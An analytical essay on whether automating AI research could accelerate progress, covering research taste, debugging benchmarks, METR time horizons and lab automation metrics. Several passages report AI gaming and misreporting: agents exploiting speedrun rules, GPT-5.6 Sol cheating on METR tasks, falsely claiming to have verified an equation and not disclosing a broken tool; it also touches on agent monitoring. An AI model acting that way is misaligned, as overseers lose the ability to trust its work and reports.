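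Repeated jumps could still produce self-sustaining acceleration. If the improvements that agents find make the next model more capable, that model can find improvements that the last one couldn't. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of the time horizon has to bring enough improvements to more than double it again in the next generation. That depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current model's reach, which nobody knows. Cunningham and Shetty call this part of their model a proof of concept.

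### Ways around the limit

The ceiling stays fixed only if the share of tasks left to people stays fixed. Each time that share halves, the ceiling doubles at σ = 0 and rises about sixfold at σ = 0.61. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows that progress can keep accelerating even if people always have some tasks left, provided their share shrinks fast enough and AI labour grows fast enough. An explosion therefore does not strictly require full automation.

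This reply fails if the last tasks are much harder for AI to learn than the earlier ones, or if new tools keep creating new work for people. In an example that Benjamin Jones reports from the economist Bronwyn Hall, computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the work. Physics is an imperfect guide, though, because those computers couldn't learn people's other tasks, and more general AI systems might.

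Researchers might also skip a task or rearrange the work to need less of it. If one kind of project needs people for 10% of the work and another needs them for 2%, a laboratory that switches to the second raises its maximum speedup under Amdahl's law from 10 times to 50 times. The switch helps as long as the second kind of project remains about as useful as the first. Under the apple-picking model, this may not last long, because a laboratory that sticks to work AI can do mostly alone will use up the improvements available there.

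Some steps are also too important to skip. Jones suggests asking how much a mistake in one step would damage the result. For example, somebody had to fix the instability in hyper-connections, but one later project could do without Muon's clipping rule.

Jones also suggests looking at what happened when an important task became vastly faster. In a minute, a computer can do a calculation for a large statistical analysis that would take him a lifetime by hand, but progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. Economists have had decades to reorganise their work around fast calculation, which suggests that reorganising has limits too.

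A third possibility is to replace good judgement with many small attempts. Suppose one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in a hundred of an AI system's ideas does. The AI system can match the researcher by trying twenty times as many. This is practical if each attempt takes little compute and it is clear whether the idea worked. Karpathy's agent met both conditions, and each of its trials took about five minutes on one chip. It succeeded even though only about 3% of its changes were useful. If every trial had been as large as the biggest tests of Muon, the same search would have taken 700 large training runs, and cheap AI labour would have replaced human judgement only by using far more experimental compute.

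The value of judgement also depends on whether one result helps predict the next. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that if good ideas are scattered at random, intelligence doesn't help, and progress depends only on how many ideas researchers can test. If there are patterns, a researcher who understands them can avoid many tests.

More attempts also don't help if none of them includes the right idea. Under the standard idea-production equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability* calls this implausible. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly objects that doubling the number of researchers can't speed up progress by the same proportion indefinitely. Making many attempts is therefore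 a better substitute for judgement when adjusting a small model's settings than when choosing a new research direction.

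## Choosing what to research

Before a laboratory can make many attempts that each take few resources, someone has to decide what to attempt. Strategic decisions like this determine what the laboratory works on and what it concludes from the results. Research taste is skill in making these decisions, which fall roughly into four kinds.

| Decision | Example | What reveals a mistake |
|---|---|---|
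| Setting goals | Whether to train models to reason at length before answering | A rival's success, perhaps years later |
| Picking hypotheses | Whether a wider residual stream might help | A set of trial runs |
| Allocating compute between projects | Which team gets most of the chips this month | Often nothing, because nobody runs the projects that lost |
| Judging results | Whether Muon's advantage in small runs is real and will last | A larger run |

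*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, divides AI research along similar lines. Experiment selection means thinking up experiments, ranking them and interpreting the results, while experiment implementation means coding, running and monitoring them. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over implementation first.

### What researchers expected in 2024

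Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers in 2024, half of whom had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in open-source projects. All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results (Owen 2024, *Automation of AI R&D*).

| Expected difficulty | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Easier to automate | Writing prototypes, debugging, monitoring training runs |
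| Unclear | Planning experiments in detail, making existing code more efficient, organising large training jobs |
| Harder to automate | Choosing a research direction, analysing results |

The researchers disagreed about the pace. Two expected AI agents to carry out whole experiments from plain-language instructions within five years, while another called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The optimists were closer to the truth about coding, since AI systems were writing most of the code at AI companies within two years.

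Six of the eight stressed that planning is vital to a project, although it seems to take little time compared with engineering. By Amdahl's law, if choosing what to do takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI does everything else instantly, research can go up to twenty times faster even if the AI has no research taste. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) similarly argues that even if Claude, the company's AI model, never acquires good taste, researchers who spend most of their time setting directions can each steer far more work than before.

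At that limit, though, a researcher spends all their time choosing and interpreting experiments, and has twenty times as many to handle. One interviewee doubted that researchers could still choose well under those conditions, and told Owen that good research on a new problem requires writing the code yourself and noticing each decision along the way. If so, handing over the coding could slowly make people worse at choosing and interpreting experiments.

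Agents can make results harder to interpret. One interviewee in Owen (2024), *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, imagined asking an agent to test a method from a paper and hearing that it didn't work. The researcher would then have to work out whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake.

### Why judgement may be hard to train

AI systems learn to code from an enormous supply of existing code, and tests quickly show whether a new program works. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, but researchers get a clear score for few of their decisions. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite this difference to explain why they expect AI to learn experiment selection later than coding.

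Karpathy's agent ran trials of about five minutes each, so one chip could give a learner 288 results a day. A company that changes the design of its largest model might find out only once or twice a year whether the change was right, after a final run that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even then, it never learns how the rejected designs would have performed at that scale.

It is also unclear what the score should measure. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI systems are getting better at rapid trial and error on narrow signals, such as prediction error or benchmark scores. These gains matter, but they are not the kind of idea that led people to train GPT-3. AI research is messier, and involves exploring data and launching runs on a hunch. In the development of Tülu 3, an open model, a small set of synthetic examples meant to teach it to follow instructions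 also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Interconnects calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by optimizing for a target.

The improvement showed up in abilities that developers routinely test, so an agent that checked a wide range of scores after every run might have noticed it too. This weakens the example. It is harder to see how an agent would learn that a line of research is worth starting.

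AI systems could practice on questions whose answers already exist. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training them to predict the result of an experiment before it runs. They also suggest asking a model whose training data ends six months ago to pick the most promising breakthroughs since then. Both exercises avoid a wait of months by using answers from the record, although Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that reliable answers may be hard to get for such tasks. The public record is also skewed because researchers publish far more of their successes than their failures.

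### What a good choice is worth in compute

Suppose there are 100 untested ideas, ten of which work, and testing each one takes one run. A laboratory with enough compute for 30 runs will find three of the ten on average if it picks at random. If its taste is good enough that one in three picks works, it will find all ten. Finding all ten by picking at random would take 100 runs, so at this budget, that level of taste is as useful as having about 3.3 times the compute.

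If both laboratories instead had 100 runs, each could test every idea, and research taste would no longer change what they find. Taste matters most when there are many more plausible ideas than runs.

Research taste also saves compute on the large runs that follow small trials. Suppose a small trial passes 90% of the ideas that work and, by chance, 10% of those that don't, and the laboratory checks every pass with a large run. If researchers pick 100 ideas at random and one in ten works, nine good ideas and nine bad ones pass, so half of the large runs are wasted. If better taste raises the share that work to one in three, 30 good ideas and about seven bad ones pass, so less than a fifth of the large runs are wasted.

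In the CES formula, better research taste that makes each experiment twice as informative has the same effect as doubling experimental compute. At equal weights and ρ = −0.4, this improvement raises the ceiling on research from 5.7 to 11.3 times today's pace. With today's amounts of labour and compute, it would speed up research by only 38%. Better taste becomes more valuable as AI labour grows abundant and compute becomes the scarce input.

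Fast coding also makes it more important how a company allocates its compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a company that gives its best team all of its compute instead of a fifth. At present that team might work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the extra chips would sit idle or do minor work while the team wrote code. If AI wrote the code almost instantly, the team might work five times as fast. Concentrating compute on one project would then make sense more often, and a poor choice of project would waste more of it.

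Once a laboratory wastes no runs, it can improve further only by having better ideas to choose from. In an early model of research that Lifland built in 2024, a team with taste T considers T random candidates and runs the best one to completion. How much this helps depends on how much the ideas differ in value. The table shows the expected value of the chosen experiment, compared with one picked at random, when all candidates take equally long.

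| Candidates considered per experiment | Values spread evenly from zero to a maximum | A few ideas worth far more than the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 28 |

In the right-hand column, ideas above any given value are four times as common as ideas above twice that value. Better taste can therefore keep increasing the yield, whereas in the middle column it can at most double it. Both columns assume that the team can recognise the best candidate without running any of them, which is the difficult part.

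### How forecasters put numbers on taste

Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that the value of taste can still rise a lot. They ran the survey that Davidson cites, of eight researchers they knew at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The respondents estimated a sixfold gap between a company of top employees and one of median employees. Their median estimate of the part due to taste alone was a factor of 3.25.

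Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that cutting a leading company's compute to a tenth would cut its pace of research to 40%. If increasing compute has the same proportional effect, a company of median researchers would need about 19 times as much compute to make up for a 3.25-fold difference in taste. It could easily need more. In an informal poll of researchers that they cite, the median respondent expected a tenfold increase in compute to speed up research by between 1.2 and 2 times. Even with a twofold speedup, the company would need 50 times as much compute to match the better taste.

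The takeoff forecast builds on these guesses. It estimates that a superhuman coder, an AI system that implements experiments better and faster than anyone but lacks superhuman taste, would make algorithmic progress five times faster. A superhuman AI researcher, which also has the taste of the best people, would make it 25 times faster. A third system exceeds the best researchers by twice the gap between them and the median. Applying the factor of 3.25 twice gives about 10, and multiplying this by 25 gives progress 250 times faster than without AI.

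These numbers rest on eight opinions about colleagues, extrapolated far beyond the range of people anyone has observed. Such guesses also compound easily. When Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the separate ways in which superhuman researchers might help and combined them, they got a 417-fold speed-up, which they thought was too high, so they relied on surveys instead. They still think experiment selection could improve at least a thousandfold beyond the best people, partly because they see no sign of diminishing returns among the most able researchers. In the right-hand column of the table, even a thousandfold gain over random choice would require weighing over a million candidates for each experiment.

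Better taste in choosing experiments is also their answer to Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does nothing to speed up implementation, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law then limits the speedup to a factor of two, but progress can still be much faster if AI picks experiments that are each ten times as valuable. This reply is sound if AI has better taste than people. If AI is very good at implementation but people must still choose the experiments, their time limits progress again. This second case is closer to the present situation.

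*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to that forecast, models coding and taste separately. Automated coding lets a company implement experiments faster, while better taste helps it learn more from each one. Once AI does all the coding, further coding improvements matter less and less because compute for experiments runs short. In the model, a fast acceleration then usually depends on a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last.

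Whether progress accelerates depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of capability takes 30% more research effort than the one before, while the amounts of computing power and coding stay constant. If taste improves by 40% over each doubling, the next doubling takes 93% as long and progress accelerates, but if taste improves by only 20%, the next takes 108% as long and progress slows.

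The model's results are very sensitive to this rate, but nobody has a long series of measurements of AI taste from which to estimate it. The model also assumes that the value of taste rises exponentially with a researcher's standing among other people. Under this assumption, if someone three standard deviations above the median picks experiments 3.7 times as valuable, someone nine standard deviations above picks experiments about 50 times as valuable. There is no way to check the second figure because no such person has ever lived.

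### Tests of AI judgement

Anthropic tested its models on real research decisions. It searched records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026 for sessions on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

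Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, made the better choice in 51% of these 129 moments. Mythos Preview did so in 64% of them in April 2026. With this many cases, the margin of error on the second figure is about eight percentage points.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a score above 50% does not mean that the model had better judgement than the researchers. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Taking the 64% for weak decisions and the 20% for strong ones at face value, a model would make better choices overall only if more than two thirds of researchers' decisions were weak. The comparison is better evidence of improvement between models, though a model from the same family acted as the judge. All of the decisions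 were about the next step in an investigation already under way.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested an earlier decision, whether a proposal is worth pursuing. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research and had ten safety researchers score them. They used the scores to select 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and saw a clear difference in quality. AI models then had to say which proposal in each pair that researcher preferred.

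Fable 5, another Anthropic model, did best, choosing the preferred answer 60% of the time, which is only just distinguishable from guessing on so few pairs. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on each answer. Every other model performed no better than chance, including several released in the summer of 2026. Other researchers' scores agreed with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Some of the models' failures looked correctable. Models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that prompted it, and changing the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

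The raw data make the human score look less impressive. Two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, before they discussed their disagreements and before Baig and colleagues removed the uncertain cases. The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in safety research. A model could match their opinions perfectly without being able to predict which projects would succeed.

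Opinions of unfinished work can mislead. In a study of research ideas about language processing, expert reviewers who didn't know each idea's source rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. After other researchers carried the ideas out, scores fell more for the AI-generated ideas than for the human ones, and most of the AI ideas' advantage disappeared.

A fuller test gives an agent a research question and lets it do the entire project. Evaluators gave AI agents the questions from two papers, by different teams, that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. Each paper's original researchers then graded the agent's work. The agents managed all of the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, and people who have spent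 months on a question may undervalue an approach unlike their own. Still, both agents failed after completing the engineering, which the 2024 interviewees had expected to be automated first.

Agents do far better when people set the goal and decide how to measure success. In April 2026, Anthropic described agents that studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models at production scale. The agents chose hypotheses well when given a score, but the work left open whether improving that score would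 matter in practice.

The same pattern appeared earlier on a smaller scale. According to METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, two AI models from 2024 found better solutions than any of the nine human experts to a problem that involved speeding up chip code. METR warned that its test problems had clearer objectives and quicker feedback than real research engineering.

### A lasting limit or a lag

Anthropic suspects that AI systems are only temporarily behind in research taste, the ability to judge what is worth researching, because they were also once bad at explaining jokes and solving riddles about language, and then improved. It adds that revolutionary ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well.

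Counting research ideas understates the importance of the few that produce large gains. Gundlach and colleagues traced most past efficiency gains to two changes. An AI system that made only incremental improvements could therefore keep a laboratory busy and still miss most of the progress. Good judgment about what to research would not have been enough to achieve those gains, however, because they also required larger training runs.

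The tests support the idea of a lag more for some decisions than for others. Models have improved at choosing the next step when the consequences appear within the same working session. Their ability to judge whole proposals has hardly improved, even though the models in *TASTE* span almost a year in which AI coding improved a great deal. This is evidence against the hope that research taste develops automatically with engineering skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this hope only a 15% chance. They gave a 55% chance that the missing skills would require new training exercises, and a 30% chance that they would require a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from much less data. Anthropic also acknowledges that more compute and data might not produce great judgement.

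People may also keep some of these decisions for reasons unrelated to skill. Interconnects doubts that companies will let AI researchers freely spend billions of dollars' worth of scarce compute. Competition would put pressure on companies to change this policy if AI systems had a visible record of allocating compute better than people do. Building such a record requires many decisions with known outcomes, which strategic research lacks.

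*Research is exploration* argues that research taste is a set of rules of thumb learned from the results of experiments, rather than a general ability. Thinking for longer helps a little, but then the researcher needs more feedback from reality. How fast an AI system acquires taste would therefore depend on how many experiments it sees and how much it learns from each. It could get some of this experience second-hand, from textbooks, interviews with experts or the logs that AI companies keep of past experiments. Second-hand experience might be enough to match today's best researchers, but it covers only what people have already tried. To develop taste in new areas, an AI system would need new experiments, which would use the experimental compute that good taste was supposed to save.

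## Hard debugging and long engineering tasks

Debugging also takes judgement and experimental compute, because an engineer who suspects a cause usually has to run something to check it. How much of each it takes depends heavily on how the failure shows up.

### From a crash to a silent failure

In a fairly easy case described by Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, instead of the two to three days it would normally take.

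A crash suits this kind of search because each test clearly shows whether the job crashes or keeps running. Everything had also worked before the upgrade, so the list of possible causes was short.

A large training run can also fail without an error message. The model keeps improving, but more slowly than the team predicted from small runs. At first, the team can't tell whether something is broken or the prediction was too optimistic. If something is broken, the cause might be damaged text in the training data, rounding errors, a faulty chip that returns wrong numbers, or a method that stops working at this size, as the original hyper-connections did.

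The table gives invented costs and probabilities for such a case, assuming that exactly one of the suspected causes is the real one and that each test is conclusive.

| Suspect | Test | Cost in chip-hours | Chance that it is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Run the same calculation on every chip and compare the answers | 1,000 | 10% |
| Data | Repeat the last stretch of training on different text | 10,000 | 40% |
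| Numerics | Repeat it with more precise arithmetic | 20,000 | 30% |
| Method | Train smaller models with and without the new component | 60,000 | 20% |

Starting with the test that has the highest chance of success per chip-hour uses the least compute on average. Here that means working down the table, which takes an expected 1,000 + 0.9 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 20,000 + 0.2 × 60,000, or 32,000 chip-hours. Working up the table would take about 81,000.

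Now suppose an engineer notices that the trouble began in the hour when new machines joined the run, and raises the estimated chance of a hardware fault to 90%. The expected compute use falls to about 4,400 chip-hours. A laboratory without such an engineer could substitute compute for some of this judgement by running all four tests at once. It would wait no longer than the slowest test takes, but it would use 91,000 chip-hours, about twenty times as many.

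Real tests are less conclusive because training results vary by chance and some faults may appear only in the full-size model. A silent bug in a small experiment can also make a good idea look bad, and the team may then drop the idea without looking for the bug.

### Optimising against a clear score

AI systems do much better when a program can score every attempt. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. The code must still pass the same correctness checks, so Claude can rewrite it, time it and try again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

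Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing models is more informative, since they all start from the same code. The comparison with people is also limited because it doesn't show what a researcher could achieve in a month.

METR chose a problem on which people had already spent much longer. This was the public competition to train a small model quickly, known as the NanoGPT speedrun. To compare agents with people, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon. If S_A(x) is the improvement an agent achieves with a budget of x dollars, and S_H(x) is what people achieve with the same budget, the expenditure horizon x* is the budget at which the two are equal:

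$$S_A(x^*) = S_H(x^*)$$

For the same budget, agents achieve more than people below x* and less above it. They fall behind at larger budgets because they run out of improvements sooner, as in the apple-picking model. If agents stopped falling behind at large budgets, the two curves would never cross and the measure would no longer apply.

METR estimated the human curve partly from interviews. Two of the most successful entrants estimated that six of their records had taken about 140 hours and improved the training time by 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled those estimates up to match what the entrants reported. That gave about 16 hours per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500 at $150 an hour.

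The true figure could be considerably higher. One of the two entrants also spent around 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of roughly 24 hours per record that the two reported.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each and access to 32 H100 chips. The models started from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. Because training times vary by chance, METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300, and the table shows how much the results for the best two depend on the assumed cost of human progress.

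| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The improvements themselves depend less on this assumption. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, equivalent to one or two human contributions. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the speedrun by April 2026, so the agents' horizons are around 1% of the total.

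The speed-ups were 52-fold in one test and 1.5% in the other largely because the starting code was different, although the tests also used different models. Experts have already worked extensively on a laboratory's most important training code, so the NanoGPT result is probably the better guide to how much an agent could improve it. Much other research code has had little attention, and an agent could improve it a lot.

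The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Accepting only those ideas would have kept about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and half of that from GPT-5.5. Some of the rejected changes exploited the rules, for example by freezing part of the model just before it reached the target. The maintainer's favourite idea was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the step times in its training logs.

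People and agents also searched differently. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution. The two entrants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records. One told METR that the bottleneck had been ideas rather than compute, which is unsurprising when a training run takes less than two minutes. One of the two usually began by looking through a trained model for something odd, such as a weight stuck at zero, and then formed a hypothesis to test. METR attributes some of the agents' heavy compute use to its own setup, which gave them constant access to the chips. It expects that a more efficient setup would lower the cost without raising the maximum speed-up much.

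In the human data, surprisingly, the labour needed for each 1% improvement stayed about the same as entrants halved the training time from 3 minutes to 1.5. This implies a β close to zero in the idea-production equation, but METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the hours behind the estimate are largely guesswork.

METR measured only agents working alone, so the study doesn't show how much they help a person who supplies the ideas. The developers may have trained their models on this problem, which would inflate the agents' results. But the starting record already included some improvements by AI, which would have the opposite effect. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the study leaves out newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

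OpenAI's tests offer some support for Cunningham and colleagues' idea that AI may get better at only some kinds of algorithmic improvement. In one test, an agent has five hours and one chip to improve a model by further training, and must choose the data and method itself. OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. With more time to reason, models sometimes fitted their work too closely to the test, which made the results worse.

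### Tests built from real bugs

OpenAI also tests debugging directly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an evaluation with 41 real bugs from the company's internal research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. In the six tasks closest to a silent failure, the model has to rediscover misbehaviour in another model, or a faulty training environment, without any hint of what to look for.

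Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs, which is below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, scored lower than Astra but higher than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, scored slightly below the GPT-5.6 models they replaced. With only 41 bugs, the uncertainty range for Astra's score is about 63% to 88%, so small differences between models mean little.

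An earlier OpenAI test, OPQA, used problems that had delayed the company's own projects. OpenAI dropped it after a review found that some were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Such problems lower scores and can make AI look less capable than it is.

The 41 bugs come from actual research, so they are better evidence about a laboratory than most public benchmarks. But researchers had already noticed and solved them all, so the set leaves out failures that nobody detected or could explain. OpenAI expects debugging to improve earlier than other research skills because many debugging tasks require searching large amounts of information but no new infrastructure.

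A score of 78% is also a poor measure of how much time AI saves. If Astra fixed its 32 bugs instantly and people needed the usual time for the other nine, debugging would be at most 4.6 times as fast. If those nine took people three times as long as the rest on average, it would be at most 2.2 times as fast. Both figures assume that people know immediately which bugs the model has failed to fix.

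That assumption matters because an agent that misreports its work creates a new silent failure. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, quotes a case from OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. When someone challenged this, the model found that its script had filled in the expected answer. Newer models may misreport less. In a test where the search tool was broken, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in 77.8% of its answers, and Astra in 1.6%.

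Anthropic measures how often Claude succeeds at everyday work for its staff. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A task counted as a success if another copy of Claude judged that the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. This measure covers a much wider range of work than 41 bugs, but the judge can miss a fault that the user also missed, and the mix of tasks changes over time.

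Respondents to the company's opinion surveys are more cautious. METR notes that the system card for Mythos Preview reports a survey in which only 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on the software around it.

Some very long jobs are easier than their length suggests. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about ten hours per fix, so Claude could do the job as a series of tasks that would each take a person about a day. A team can't divide the work of debugging a silent failure in a large run this way until it knows where the fault is.

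### How long a task AI can finish

According to Anthropic, METR's 50% time horizon was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. METR warns in its regularly updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Cheating makes newer models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard agent software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task prohibited. The model's estimated time horizon depended so heavily on how METR counted these attempts that METR didn't consider the estimate robust. METR still judged from other evidence, including incident reports, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

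A model that fails half the time is of limited use for work that is hard to check. Suppose the risk of failure is the same in every hour of a task. A model with a 50% horizon of h then has an 80% horizon of

$$h_{80} = h\,\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32\,h$$

For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, this gives a horizon of just under 4 hours at 80% success and about 10 minutes at 99%. Anthropic says the 50% and 80% horizons are both doubling about every four months. On these assumptions, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about six and a half months after the 50% horizon does.

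METR's tasks have clear instructions and a pass mark, so they are more like the optimisation tests than like debugging a silent failure. METR points out that scoring tasks only as pass or fail loses information about partial success. The method also doesn't fully specify how much compute an agent may use for experiments, although the amount could determine whether the agent succeeds at AI research.

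The small number of tasks was another weakness. *How to game the METR plot* objects that in 2025, when the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, METR had only 14 tasks of that length. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps by accident. METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

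Horizons may be much shorter on real research tasks. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) reads a chart of OpenAI's own research tasks as showing an 80% horizon that has stayed flat at about 15 minutes. This is about a fifteenth of the 4 hours calculated above. Work inside a company often has vague goals and depends on unwritten knowledge, which could explain much of the difference.

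The flat line is harder to interpret because researchers may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which could keep the success rate at a given length the same even as the models get better. To separate changes in the models from changes in the tasks, OpenAI would have to give successive models the same tasks, as it does with the 41 bugs.

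## Signs that the bottleneck is moving inside companies

If AI takes over coding and some debugging but leaves other steps to people, the output of the automated steps should rise steeply, while the laboratory's total output rises less. Work should pile up at the steps people still do, and staff should spend more of their time on them.

Suppose a team writes 100 changes to its code each week and its reviewers can read 120. AI raises the number of new changes to 400 a week. The team can still merge only 120 of them, so its output rises by 20% even though it writes changes four times as fast. The other 280 join a queue each week. After four weeks the queue holds 1,120 changes, which is more than nine weeks of work for the reviewers.

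Companies rarely let a queue like this keep growing. They may move engineers from writing to reviewing, have AI read the changes, check them less carefully, or stop writing changes that nobody has time to read. A short queue therefore doesn't prove that reviewing no longer slows the team. Knowing how staff spend their time and how fast the finished product is improving also helps.

### How much of the work AI does

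Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index divides the company's AI research and development into 378 task categories and weights each by the staff time it takes. Claude models rate how far AI has taken over each category.

The ratings use a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it completes most of the task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, nobody is involved. Anjaly Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that 26% of the work had reached level 4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

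These levels describe how people and AI divide the work, and the time saved could vary a lot within a level. Suppose level 4 tasks take a tenth of the staff time they used to, level 3 tasks take half, and the remaining tenth of the work takes as long as before. Staff would then do the same work 2.2 times faster. If level 3 tasks saved only a fifth of the time, the figure would drop to 1.6. Nearly two thirds of the work is at level 3, so the overall speedup depends mostly on how much time people save while they direct AI closely.

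The distinction between close direction and supervision is also a matter of judgement, and Anthropic's own models make that judgement. A slightly more generous rater could put a lot of work at level 4 instead of level 3 without any change in what people do.

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is conservative because it covers only lines merged into the main codebase, and because the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically.

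By the second quarter of 2026, engineers were also merging eight times as many lines of code per person per day as in 2024. The rate had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic thinks the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

All these lines passed whatever checks Anthropic required. If engineers spent 15% of their time in 2024 reading one another's code, reading eight times as much with the same care would take 120% of their time. They must spend less time on each line, leave some of the reading to AI, or both. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When Anthropic tried it on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that had caused incidents on the company's website. Even with this help, Anthropic describes human review as a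 new bottleneck. The company also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

Anthropic's monitoring of its agents shows how little human attention each piece of work can get. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents are running on the company's most-used internal platform at any moment. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. The monitors look for dangerous actions, so a transcript they pass may still contain poor research.

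### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements, and people still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

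They also help with much of the work in between. Over the previous six months, someone stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The time an agent saves depends on how long this help takes. If a person spends 15 minutes correcting an agent during a six-hour task, the agent can still save more than 95% of the person's time. If the person has to spend two hours understanding what the agent has done, the saving is about two thirds.

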